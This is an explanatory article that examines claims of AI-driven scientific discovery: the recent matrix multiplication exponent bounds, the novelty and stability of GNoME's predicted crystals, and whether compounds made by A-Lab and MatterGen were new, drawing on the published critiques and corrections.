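In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the bound to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. The team included three of the specialists behind the previous record. Their new optimizer could handle about 7 million parameters, compared with the 25,000 used for the previous record, and it lowered the bound by about 0.000097 by itself. Refining that optimizer with AlphaEvolve brought the total gain to 0.000162. About 60% of the improvement therefore came before AlphaEvolve was used, which is clear because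 the team reported the result without it separately.

Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, then lowered the upper bound on ω to 2.371159. The paper, dated 6 October 2026, lists this result last in a table of records from 1969 onwards. On the same day, OpenAI published its 722 mathematical manuscripts, one of which proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Zadeh's result was a correct improvement, by 0.000018 on the August bound and by 0.000010 on the lowest other entry in the table, but OpenAI's bound was lower by a further 0.12, about 28 times the whole gain since 1990. A claim to the best exponent therefore needs a date, and for October 2026 the month alone is not enough.

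OpenAI's proof shows that fast algorithms exist without constructing one. According to *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), it bounds every point of an abstract space that Strassen introduced for comparing problems like matrix multiplication. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extends the bound to every number system in which division works, and shows that the same ingredients cannot give a bound lower than 9/4.

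### An explicit algorithm that nobody can run

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, supplied the missing algorithm by generalizing a trick from OpenAI's proof. Suppose one polynomial *A* has to be multiplied by a list of others, P₁, P₂ and so on. Pass forms *c* combinations, each of which is one polynomial on the list minus the next one shifted by a place:

Eⱼ = Pⱼ − *z*Pⱼ₊₁

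After multiplying each combination by *A*, one shifts and adds the results. The middle terms cancel, leaving only the first and last products, at opposite ends of the sum. The first product can be read directly, and the others can be recovered one after another. In this way *c* multiplications yield *c* + 1 products.

That alone gains nothing, because the combinations are slightly longer than the original polynomials. But the sum has an empty stretch between its two ends, with enough room for the useful part of one more product. So *c* multiplications yield *c* + 2 products. Repeating the trick in many variables at once compounds the saving, and the construction reaches any exponent above

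(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*).

For large *c*, the two logarithms are close to 3/*c* and 2/*c*, so the expression approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. At *c* = 10 it is already 2.367, lower than any bound the laser method had produced.

Lean has checked the central parts of both proofs. OpenAI's formal proof is about 20,700 lines long and covers the 9/4 bound for complex numbers. Pass's is about 3,600 lines long, and an AI system called Aristotle wrote it in a single run. It proves that, for any exponent above 9/4, there is a correct program for multiplying *n* × *n* matrices of fractions whose number of operations, including additions, grows no faster than *n* to that exponent. The paper's version for whole numbers and its estimate of how many digits the intermediate results need rest only on the written argument.

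Pass describes the algorithm as "galactic," a term for methods that are faster only at sizes that never occur in practice. Even to improve on Strassen's exponent of 2.807, the construction as written needs matrices with more than 10²⁰⁰ rows, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A tighter analysis might reduce that number enormously and still leave the algorithm useless. The older records had the same weakness, and Zadeh notes that an exponent alone does not show at what size an algorithm becomes worthwhile. The exponent fell from 2.81 to 2.25 without making any matrix multiplication faster in practice.

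### The matching lower bound

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that no matrix multiplication algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the argument as a proof by contradiction. If an algorithm beat 9/4, certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different could be compressed repeatedly until they were smaller than another theorem allows. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, which would have meant multiplying two matrices takes barely more work than writing them down.

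The Lean version proves that the exponent is exactly 9/4 for programs that add, subtract and multiply. It leaves out division, which the written theorem allows, and the theorem's more precise statement that multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. Leaving out division matters little for the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems.

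Therefore, nobody can improve on 9/4 as they did on 2.371159. The result settles much less about small matrices. For the 4×4 case, the new formula shows only that at least 12 multiplications are needed, which is weaker than the existing lower bound of 34.

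## Were the crystals predicted by GNoME new?

Known crystals are not all listed in one catalogue, as the exact best multiplication counts for small matrices are, so a claim to have found new ones depends on which databases the researchers checked. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) had discovered 2.2 million new crystals, which are solids whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. DeepMind classed about 380,000 of them as stable. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) called the result "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity" in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*.

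The claim that GNoME predicted new, stable crystals rests on two baselines. A crystal counts as stable based on how its calculated energy compares with the energies of known competing materials, and as new based on whether its formula is already in databases. Both judgments depend on what the databases contain.

DeepMind counted 48,000 known stable crystals, 20,000 from experiments and 28,000 from computer searches. GNoME raised the total to 421,000, almost nine times as many. The figure of 48,000 dates from July 2023. DeepMind could have chosen a lower baseline, the total of 35,000 from 2021, when it took the database copies that GNoME started from.

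DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), also equated the 2.2 million crystals with "nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge." It doesn't explain the figure, but computer searches had added 28,000 stable crystals in a decade, or 2,800 a year, and 2.2 million divided by 2,800 is 786. If that is the source, the comparison is lopsided, because the 28,000 crystals had all passed the final test of stability and most of the 2.2 million had not. The 381,000 that did pass would represent 136 years at the same rate.

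### How GNoME searched

GNoME is a group of neural networks that estimate a crystal's energy. They were used in an entirely computational search for stable crystals. Part of the search started from known crystals and replaced some or all of the atoms of one element with those of another. The rest started from chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising formula. The networks discarded most of the candidates, and the team checked the others with density functional theory (DFT), a standard way to approximate energies from quantum mechanics. The results became training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of checked candidates that proved stable rose from under 6% to over 80% for the substituted crystals.

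### Stable compared with what?

A compound counts as stable if its energy is lower than that of any mixture of known substances with the same overall composition. On a graph of energy against composition, the lowest-energy substances and mixtures form a boundary called the convex hull. Stable compounds lie on it and unstable ones lie above it.

Suppose the energies of two elements, A and B, are set to zero, and their only known compound is AB, at −100 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. A search predicts a new compound, A₃B, at −60 meV per atom. The four atoms in A₃B could instead form one unit of AB and two spare atoms of A, with an average energy of (2 × −100 + 2 × 0) / 4 = −50 meV per atom. A₃B is 10 meV per atom lower, so it is stable.

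Now someone adds A₂B, at −90 meV per atom, to the database. The same four atoms could form A₂B and one spare atom of A, with an average energy of (3 × −90 + 0) / 4 = −67.5 meV per atom. A₃B is then 7.5 meV per atom above the hull and counts as unstable, although its own energy has not changed.

If the energies are right, adding a competing phase can lower the convex hull but never raise it. A gap in the database can therefore make an unstable compound look stable, but not the reverse.

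GNoME's own results show how large this effect can be. All 2.2 million crystals were stable compared with earlier databases, but only 381,000, about one in six, remained on the hull when they were also compared with one another. GNoME's crystals also displaced at least 5,000 compounds that had counted as stable in the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD), two public collections of calculated crystals. Merchant and colleagues acknowledged that future discoveries could displace GNoME's crystals in the same way. The count also depends on the cut-off. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) reports 554,054 GNoME structures within 1 meV per atom of the hull.

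The energies are approximate. Merchant and colleagues recalculated some of them with a more accurate form of DFT, and 84% of the new compounds with two or three elements stayed stable, compared with about 90% for the Materials Project. Differences between databases can be larger. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) found that 14 of 31 predicted compounds that appear in more than one database were stable according to one and unstable according to another. Ti₂Pt₈Ge was 45 meV per atom below the hull in the Materials Project and 103 meV above it in Alexandria, another large database. The predicted structure did not form when they melted the elements together.

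Calculated stability is also only a proxy for whether anyone can make a compound. Diamond exists despite having a higher energy than graphite. The calculations also ignore the effects of temperature, so a compound they place on the hull may never form. Merchant and colleagues listed "synthesizability" among the open problems in their paper. The announcement was less careful and described GNoME as multiplying the number of "technologically viable materials."

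### New compared with what?

GNoME started from a March 2021 copy of the Materials Project and a June 2021 copy of OQMD. When the team replaced elements in known crystals, it kept only formulas that neither copy contained. This prevented a slightly distorted version of a known crystal from passing as new, but it allowed a known structure with one element replaced by a chemically similar one.

Yttrium and the 14 rare-earth metals have such similar chemistry that a known compound containing one of them suggests 14 more formulas by substitution. If a formula contains two of these metals in equal amounts, there are 105 possible pairs. Any of these formulas missing from a database would count as new relative to it, but a chemist who knew the original compound could have guessed many of them.

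*Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 GNoME entries with 81,531 formulas added since 1980 to the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of experimentally determined inorganic crystals. Only 3.6% of the GNoME entries used a set of elements found in those formulas, but 76.8% had atoms in a familiar ratio. The 5,000 entries may not be typical of the full GNoME list.

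### Cheetham and Seshadri's check

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined GNoME's predictions by hand in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024). They went through the first 250 of the 2,047 entries in the GNoME Explorer, an online archive, and ten entries chosen at random from the full list of 384,870. They asked whether each prediction was novel (more than a trivial extension of a known compound), credible (possible to make) and useful.

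Many entries were not novel. For example, GNoME predicted K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂, but chemists had known the matching phosphate, K₃Nd(PO₄)₂, since 1976. Arsenates often have the same structures as phosphates, and these two crystals are almost identical in size and shape. Cheetham and Seshadri found a known counterpart for each of the ten random entries. One was Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, which matches a known compound of zirconium, iridium and nitrogen if one treats hafnium, niobium and zirconium as interchangeable.

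GNoME's predictions often put similar elements in separate, fixed positions when they would probably mix at random in a real crystal. This usually reduces the crystal's symmetry, and the effect shows up across the whole list. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list, which cover about 34% of it, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types in the ICSD lacks one, and it accounts for 1% of structures.

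The symmetry figures are the strongest part of the critique because they do not depend on a sample. The 250 entries were not chosen at random, and Cheetham and Seshadri were looking for faults. The other ten were chosen at random, but if a tenth of the list, about 38,000 crystals, had no known counterpart, all ten crystals in a random sample would still have one about a third of the time.

Their findings are hard to reconcile with another of DeepMind's claims. Merchant and colleagues counted 45,500 new structure types among GNoME's crystals, compared with 8,000 in the Materials Project, but Cheetham and Seshadri expected very few new types. Part of the gap is probably because software can count a known structure as a new type when similar elements occupy separate positions.

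Some entries were also not credible. TbSmF₃₀ breaks the usual rules for how many bonds atoms form and contains loose fluorine molecules. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, said in 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* that most high school students could see that another prediction, H₂O₁₁, did not look right.

Cheetham and Seshadri also questioned the usefulness of some entries. They counted 18,138 that contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. A ton of uranium ore contains less than a milligram of the longest-lived form of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. The two groups make up 11% of the list, and a one-line filter could remove them. About 343,000 entries would remain, so the radioactive compounds matter more as a sign of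 poor quality control than for their effect on the total.

Cheetham and Seshadri found "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility." They argued that GNoME had produced a list of proposed compounds rather than materials, because a compound becomes a material only when it has shown some use. This objection is partly about terminology, and they did not reject the method. They found the overall compositions credible and expected some of the 384,870 entries to be strikingly novel, although they had not yet found one. In 2025, Cheetham told Nature more bluntly that they had found "quite a lot of things that were ridiculous."

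### Duplicates in the list

Vitaliy Kurlin's group at the University of Liverpool treated novelty as a geometric problem. In *The importance of definitions in crystallography* (2024), Anosova, Kurlin and Senechal reported that GNoME's database contained more than a thousand pairs of files that were identical character for character. Anosova gives the full count as 1,089 pairs, 43 groups of three and one group of four in *Thousands of exact duplicates in high-profile structural databases*. Removing the extra copies would cut 1,178 entries, or 0.3% of the database.

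Other files had the same coordinates but different elements. In one group of nine files, every number matched to the last decimal place, and the formulas differed only in their mix of yttrium, terbium, dysprosium and holmium. Atoms of different elements have different sizes, so separate calculations should give at least slightly different distances. Anosova and colleagues called such coincidences "hard-to-explain." These matches suggest a fault in how the GNoME team produced or saved some files. According to the slides, 3,248 files, under 1% of the database, have numbers that exactly match another file's.

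Near-duplicates are harder to find because small movements of atoms can change a crystal's unit cell, the repeating box that crystallographers use to describe it. In a row of atoms spaced 1 unit apart, for example, the cell has length 1 and contains one atom. If every second atom moves by 0.01, the cell doubles to length 2 and contains two atoms, so the two rows would look quite different if compared by their cells.

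Kurlin's group compares the distances between atoms instead. The method lists the distances from each atom to its nearest neighbours, usually 100 of them. In the original row the list begins 1, 1, 2, 2, and in the altered row it begins 0.99, 1.01, 2, 2. The method then pairs up the lists from the two crystals to make the differences as small as possible, which gives a single number for the distance between the crystals, 0.01 in this example. Widdowson and Kurlin (2024), in *Navigation maps of the material space for automated self-driving labs*, define a crystal's novelty as its distance from the nearest known crystal. They oppose a fixed cut-off between "same" and "different" because a long enough chain of tiny changes can connect any two crystals.

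Anosova's slides compare GNoME's crystals with two databases in this way. Distances are in ångströms (Å), and neighbouring atoms are usually one to three Å apart.

| Distance to the nearest known crystal | Matches in the ICSD | Matches in the Materials Project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 Å or less | 757 | 848 |
| 0.01 Å or less | 2,454 | 3,457 |
| 0.03 Å or less | 13,165 | 24,416 |

Even at the loosest threshold, the matches make up only 3% and 6% of GNoME's list. The method also ignores which elements are present, so a match does not show that the compound was already known. One of the slides' closest matches is between GNoME's LiScPdPt and the known compound HfInCu₂, which have no element in common. Both appear to belong to a large family of cubic crystals in which symmetry fixes every atom's position and only the cube's edge length varies. There are thousands of such compounds, so some will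 have nearly the same edge length by chance. The duplicates are therefore only weak evidence against the headline number, though they are good evidence of careless checking.

### DeepMind's reply

DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in its GNoME paper. It said that it had used known structures with different elements by design, and that scientists around the world had already made hundreds of the predicted compounds. It called the crystals "candidate materials," a more accurate term than the paper's "stable materials known to humanity."

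DeepMind's best evidence is the 736 ICSD structures that Merchant and colleagues matched to ones GNoME had reached independently. GNoME built on databases from 2021, and experimenters kept making new crystals while it ran. Merchant and colleagues also looked at 3,182 formulas that the Materials Project had added since they copied it. GNoME's database contained 2,202 of them (69%), and 91% of those had the same structure. A method that produced mostly nonsense would not have done this well, although the Materials Project includes calculated crystals as well as ones that people have made.

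The 736 matches show that GNoME can predict real compounds, but other people made those compounds without its help, so GNoME did not enable their discovery. The matches are also weak evidence of GNoME's success rate. They make up 0.2% of the stable list, but nobody has tried to make most of the rest.

Researchers have since used GNoME's data. Berkeley Lab, which runs the Materials Project, announced that 380,000 of the crystals would join that database, and A-Lab, its robotic laboratory, used some of GNoME's calculations to help choose what to make. Aykol (2024), one of GNoME's developers, cites work by Miura and colleagues as an example of the database helping chemists synthesize new materials. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* lists seventeen GNoME structures that experimenters had recently made.

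Researchers can also use GNoME's calculations to train models that simulate how atoms move. Merchant and colleagues trained one that predicted the forces on atoms in materials that were not in its training data, sometimes more accurately than a model trained on hundreds of examples of the same material. This use does not depend on whether any of the crystals are new.

### Reassessments in 2026

Song, Pang and Cheng made the most thorough check of novelty in *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (October 2026). They combined 55 databases into a collection of 14.6 million distinct crystals and compared GNoME's list with it, using progressively looser definitions of a match.

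| What counts as a match | GNoME crystals with a match |
|---|---|
| The same crystal | 3.3% |
| The same formula, whatever the structure | 9.0% |
| The same formula, or the same ratio of atoms and symmetry type | 55.0% |

The formulas of 91% of GNoME's crystals are still absent from all 55 databases, a much higher share than for any other set of crystals that Song and colleagues tested. This is partly because GNoME excluded formulas found in the Materials Project and OQMD, and partly because 87% of its crystals contain four or five elements, compared with 29% of the combined collection. Song and colleagues caution that databases cover such compounds thinly, so someone may have reported a compound even if its formula is missing.

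The 55% figure could be too high or too low. Two crystals can share a ratio of atoms and a symmetry type without having the same structure, which makes the figure too high. But a GNoME crystal that puts similar elements in separate positions can have a different symmetry type from its known relative, so the test misses the match. A match also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has made the crystal, because 98% of the combined collection comes from calculations. Some of the entries may be more recent than GNoME.

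The choice of database matters more than any of these details. When Song and colleagues looked only for the same crystal in the Materials Project, at least 97.9% of every set they tested appeared new, including crystals produced by random enumeration. Passing this test is therefore not evidence that a system is inventive.

*Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (2026) rechecked 894 compounds that an automated search other than GNoME had reported as stable. It removed duplicates and compared the rest with complete phase diagrams, which include all known competing compounds, and found that 298 were stable. Only 166 of those also had atoms in positions they would not spontaneously leave. No similar study has measured how many of GNoME's crystals remain stable, but this result suggests that the number could fall a long way.

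Laboratory tests are rarer still. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that the Materials Project, OQMD or Alexandria listed as stable or nearly stable. They chose three-element compounds whose ingredients they could melt together in an electric arc. Eight formed either the predicted structure or another ordered structure with the same formula. A later literature search showed that three of the eight were already known, including one in the ICSD that the Materials Project had labelled "theoretical." By their strictest standard, which requires an ordered compound with a previously unreported formula, three of the 34 predictions led to new materials.

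The 34 did not come from GNoME's list, so the result doesn't measure the success rate of GNoME's predictions. Success rates also vary widely with the kind of compound. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15 predicted sulfides and selenides.

They found that all eight of their successes were among the 11 compounds that passed three filters. The compound had to lie below the hull in OQMD, its atoms had to be in positions they would not spontaneously leave, and the predicted chance of different elements sharing a site at random had to be below 20%. Because they derived the filters from the same 34 results, the success rate on other compounds will probably be lower than 8 in 11. But the filters need no new DFT calculations, so anyone choosing which of GNoME's crystals to make could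 apply them first.

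## Had the compounds made by A-Lab and MatterGen been made before?

GNoME's crystals existed mostly as calculations, but two other claims of AI discovery involved compounds made in a lab. In November 2023 the team behind A-Lab, Berkeley Lab's robotic laboratory, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. In January 2025 Microsoft announced MatterGen, an AI model that generates crystal structures, and presented a newly made oxide of tantalum and chromium as evidence that it worked. Critics replied that MatterGen's oxide and most of A-Lab's products were disordered crystals of kinds chemists already knew. In a disordered crystal, different atoms share the same kind of site at random. X-ray measurements, the main evidence in both cases, often cannot distinguish such a crystal from an ordered one.

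### What an X-ray pattern shows

Chemists usually identify a powder by firing X-rays at it and recording the angles at which they reflect strongly. A crystal contains evenly spaced layers of atoms, and reflections from successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles. If the layers are a distance *d* apart and the X-rays have wavelength λ, there is a peak at the angle θ for which

λ = 2*d* sin θ.

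The positions of the peaks therefore reveal the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit. Their heights depend on which atoms sit where, because an atom scatters X-rays roughly in proportion to its number of electrons. Chemists test a proposed structure with Rietveld refinement, in which software calculates the pattern the structure would produce and adjusts details such as the size of the repeating unit until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. Different structures can produce almost identical patterns, so a close match does not prove that the proposed structure is correct.

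Suppose tin and antimony atoms alternate along a row. The row repeats every two atoms, so it produces extra peaks that a random row of the same atoms would not. In the main peaks, the waves from the two elements add together. In the extra peaks they work against each other, and only the difference remains. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony 51, so the strength of an extra peak relative to a main one is about

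((51 − 50) / (51 + 50))² ≈ 0.0001.

| Alternating elements | Electrons | Extra peak relative to main peak |
|---|---|---|
| Tin and antimony | 50 and 51 | 0.01% |
| Chromium and iron | 24 and 26 | 0.16% |
| Magnesium and nickel | 12 and 28 | 16% |

An ordinary measurement would miss the first, could easily miss the second and would show the third clearly. Other atoms in the crystal change these figures. In some crystals, ordering produces no extra peaks and only slightly changes the heights of existing ones.

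Disorder can also make a known compound look new at the prediction stage. A standard DFT calculation needs a definite atom in every position, so the Materials Project contains only ordered crystals. If a known compound is disordered, an ordered version of it can be missing from every list of calculated crystals. Once someone makes a sample, software that tests only the ordered structure may fit the measured pattern well, so the compound still looks new.

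High temperatures make the mistake more likely. At 1,000 °C, randomly mixing two elements in equal amounts can lower the free energy by about 76 meV per mixed atom. In MgTi₂NiO₆, one of A-Lab's targets, magnesium and nickel are two of every ten atoms, so mixing them can lower the free energy by about 15 meV per atom of the whole crystal. Unless the ordered version's energy is lower by more than that, the disordered version will be more stable at that temperature. The database calculations omit this effect.

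### A-Lab's 41 successes

A-Lab's robots mix powdered ingredients, heat them, grind the product and measure its X-ray pattern. AI models trained on published recipes suggest the ingredients and the temperature. If those recipes fail, an algorithm chooses the next one based on the results so far. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported trying 355 recipes for 58 target compounds. By their count, 37% of the recipes worked and 41 targets (71%) formed. Two more formed after the researchers reground or reheated samples themselves.

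The A-Lab team checked for novelty by starting from compounds that the Materials Project marked as "theoretical," meaning they had no counterpart in the ICSD. It then removed any composition that appeared in a handbook or in a set of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. Of the 432 remaining candidates, 146 would be stable in air, and the team chose 58 of these with easily obtained ingredients. It later found that six had been reported before and wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, the other 52 had not.

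A check like this can easily miss a disordered compound. For example, the ICSD lists Ni₀.₅Mg₀.₅TiO₃. Doubling every number gives MgTi₂NiO₆, the same composition as A-Lab's target, but the ICSD structure has magnesium and nickel mixed at random.

A-Lab stopped working on a target compound once a sample contained more than half of it by weight. One neural network identified the compounds in each sample, and a second AI system carried out the refinement. According to the supplementary file for *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), the team trained the second system on eight X-ray patterns, all from samples of Li₂MnO₃. The system was rewarded for reducing the mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns, regardless of whether a known compound would have fitted equally well. When the automatic fit was poor, the researchers took over, sometimes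 replacing the ordered structure with a disordered one.

### The reanalysis

Robert Palgrave, who also criticized GNoME, questioned A-Lab's results online soon after publication, then worked with Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, on a fuller analysis. In the resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

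They examined all 43 products, including the two that needed human help. Seven were partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the sample. The other 36 each had one or more of four kinds of error.

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the predicted one | 8 |
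| There is no evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version is known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

In some cases, the measurements count against the predicted structure. In the ordered form of Mg₃NiO₄, alternate layers contain different proportions of magnesium and nickel, so the structure repeats every 4.20 Å. With the usual copper X-rays (wavelength 1.54 Å), this should produce a peak at 2θ = 21.1°. The peak is missing from A-Lab's pattern, as it would be if the atoms mixed at random and made all the layers alike.

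The size of the sample's repeating unit suggests that it was an ordinary mixed oxide of magnesium and nickel. Magnesium oxide has a repeating unit of 4.214 Å and nickel oxide one of 4.172 Å, and mixtures of the two fall in between. A-Lab's value of 4.203 Å is 26% of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, close to the one-quarter share of nickel in Mg₃NiO₄. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the sample belonged to a series of such oxides that chemists had studied for years.

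In other cases, the measurements could not show whether the atoms were ordered. For MgTi₂NiO₆, ordering adds no peaks and barely changes the heights of the existing ones. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would reveal the ordering lies at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans began at 10°. Five of the products were oxides of lead and antimony with some of the antimony replaced by another metal. Chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. For the one containing tin, the ordered and disordered structures give almost identical diffraction patterns.

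The finding that A-Lab made nothing new covers both compounds that it almost certainly did not make and compounds that it did not show it had made. Leeman and colleagues argued that the burden of proof lies with the discoverer, so a known compound that explains the data should be preferred to a new one. This rule is reasonable, but it does not prove that every product was a known compound. Leeman and colleagues also had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they did not claim that their fits were definitive.

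A-Lab's critics accepted that three of its compounds, MnAgO₂, Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ and CaFe₂P₂O₉, had probably formed as predicted, but other groups had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. If the baseline is what chemists knew in 2021, when DeepMind copied the databases for GNoME, three of A-Lab's 58 targets (5%) were new. If the baseline is everything reported before A-Lab's paper, none of the 58 were new.

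A later computer search by Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026) supports the main point. Their program, described in *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, works out which more symmetrical disordered crystals an ordered one could come from, then looks for them in the ICSD. Either the program or the earlier manual search found a known disordered relative for 22 of 35 compounds that A-Lab had classed as successes. The program also found relatives for three compounds that Leeman and colleagues had not matched to a disordered ICSD entry, including Mn₂VPO₇, for which they had found no mixed version in the literature. Widdowson and Kurlin, comparing geometry alone, also found near-duplicates of A-Lab's 43 products in existing databases.

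### The reply and the correction

Chemistry World (2024) reported that Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab team, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with more data, which he said confirmed that A-Lab had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but wrote that the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve." The team also argued that the compounds were new to A-Lab because its recipe-writing models had not seen them in training.

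This is a sensible baseline for a claim about the software. If a model can suggest a working recipe for a compound missing from its training data, it has learned something general, even if chemists made the compound decades ago. But the paper's title and abstract described the materials as "novel," which readers would take to mean new to science.

The team later issued a correction. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, the team lowered the count to 36 successes out of 57 targets and explained that the targets were new to its prediction platform. The team also said that partly disordered versions of a target counted as successes. The title of the supplementary file refers to "inorganic materials" where the original paper had "novel materials."

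The revised success rate of 63% therefore measures something different from discovery, and even the relatives of Naples yellow can count toward it. The correction also weakens Szymanski and colleagues' claim that the high success rate was evidence that calculations can identify new, stable compounds. A sample that turns out to be disordered does not confirm that the ordered crystal in the database is stable, because something else formed in its place.

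### MatterGen's tantalum-chromium oxide

The MatterGen team knew about the problem and took more precautions. It checked its generated crystals against the Materials Project, Alexandria and the ICSD. It also tried to match ordered structures with disordered ones, as *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) notes. To test the model in a laboratory, the team tried to make one generated crystal, TaCr₂O₆, by heating chromium metal with tantalum oxide. The product was disordered, and the team reported it as a new compound in which tantalum and chromium share the same sites, with one tantalum atom for every two of chromium.

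In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) identified the MatterGen compound as a variant of a disordered oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. Chemists first reported that oxide in 1971 and worked out its structure in 1972. It has an entry in the ICSD and was in the reference data that the MatterGen team used to check novelty. MatterGen's training data also contained three ordered versions of the same oxide.

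The descriptions of the two structures look different because they use different orientations. One lists an oxygen atom at (0.197, 0.197, 0.5) and the other at (0.295, 0.705, 0). When Juelsholt rotated the older structure by 90° and listed all the oxygen positions, the two sets agreed to within 0.008, which is less than the measurement error. The repeating units also differ in size by less than 1%. Juelsholt concluded that MatterGen's check cannot handle different descriptions of the same crystal. The different ratios of tantalum to chromium may also have mattered, since any test that required the same formula would have treated the two oxides as different.

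Juelsholt then refitted the MatterGen team's X-ray data, starting from the 1972 structure. In this fit, tantalum makes up 43% of the metal atoms in the main compound, which is closer to the 50% of the old oxide than to the 33% of the predicted one. The new fit also gives 10% chromium oxide impurity by weight, compared with 2% in the original analysis. Juelsholt traced the difference to a setting in the original fit that treated the atoms as motionless, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition.

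The new fit is better, but it doesn't settle the composition. It required a correction for the instrument, whose details the MatterGen team had not described, and Juelsholt acknowledged that the 43% could also be wrong. The proportions of the ingredients don't show which fit is right either. With the impurity included, tantalum accounts for 36% of the metal atoms in Juelsholt's fit and 32% in the original, both close to the one-third in the target formula.

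The case against novelty is the same whichever fit is right, because tantalum shares of 33% and 43% both fall within a continuous series of tantalum-chromium oxides. The series runs from pure chromium oxide to a tantalum share of about 65%, with the same basic structure throughout. Nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen proposed, so it was new in the narrowest sense, but anyone could generate endless new compositions by changing the proportions slightly.

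A new composition in a known series can still be valuable if it has better properties. MatterGen had proposed the oxide as a very hard material, but the team measured its bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, at 169 gigapascals, lower than the older oxide's 181. The experiment shows that MatterGen can propose a composition that forms a solid with roughly the expected framework of atoms, but it is not evidence that the model can find materials chemists had missed.

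### How many predicted crystals would be disordered?

A-Lab's targets and one oxide are too few to show how common the problem is among predicted crystals. The chemist Johannes Margraf estimates that 80 to 84% of GNoME's stable crystals would be disordered in practice. If so, at most about 60,000 to 75,000 of the 381,000 would form with the predicted arrangement of atoms, even if all of them are stable.

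Nobody has tested this by making a representative sample of GNoME's crystals. In the closest laboratory test, Di Gianluca and colleagues found that ten of their 34 targets formed a disordered version of the predicted crystal. This share is much lower, but their compounds had fewer elements than most of GNoME's, so similar atoms had fewer opportunities to mix. The team also chose some compounds because a model predicted they would be ordered.

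That model, by Jakob and colleagues, takes only a compound's formula as input. It also supplied the site-sharing probabilities for their third filter, and it gave a probability above 50% for nine of the ten targets that came out disordered.

Yamazaki and colleagues found that generative models that place atoms without regard to symmetry often produced ordered versions of known disordered crystals. Models that enforce symmetry were two to four times less likely to do so.

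### What A-Lab achieved

The automation is the best-supported part of A-Lab's work. The robots ran about 21 experiments a day, and Szymanski and colleagues report that the robots processed 2,455 samples over a year and a half, with an average error rate of about 3.9%. Leeman and colleagues called many aspects of the system impressive, including its use of AI to suggest reasonable recipes from the literature.

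Other chemists had already reported CaFe₂P₂O₉, the most convincing product, when A-Lab made it, but A-Lab's recipe-choosing algorithm found its own route. The first four recipes, at 1,100 °C, gave glassy samples with little of the target. At 800 °C the same ingredients formed two simpler phosphates, and turning these into the target would release a calculated 8 meV per atom, too little to drive the reaction well. The algorithm then proposed other combinations, one of which formed a different intermediate compound. That compound's reaction with calcium oxide would release 77 meV per atom, and at 1,000 °C this route gave a sample that was 75% target.

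The evidence that A-Lab speeds up discovery is weaker. Szymanski and colleagues described the synthesis as "accelerated" but did not report how long chemists would have taken to attempt the same 58 targets. Leeman and colleagues also argue that automatic analysis of X-ray patterns is not yet reliable. If a person has to check each result, a robotic laboratory may establish that a material is new no faster than an ordinary one, even if it makes samples faster.

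## What was Google's chip-placement method compared with?

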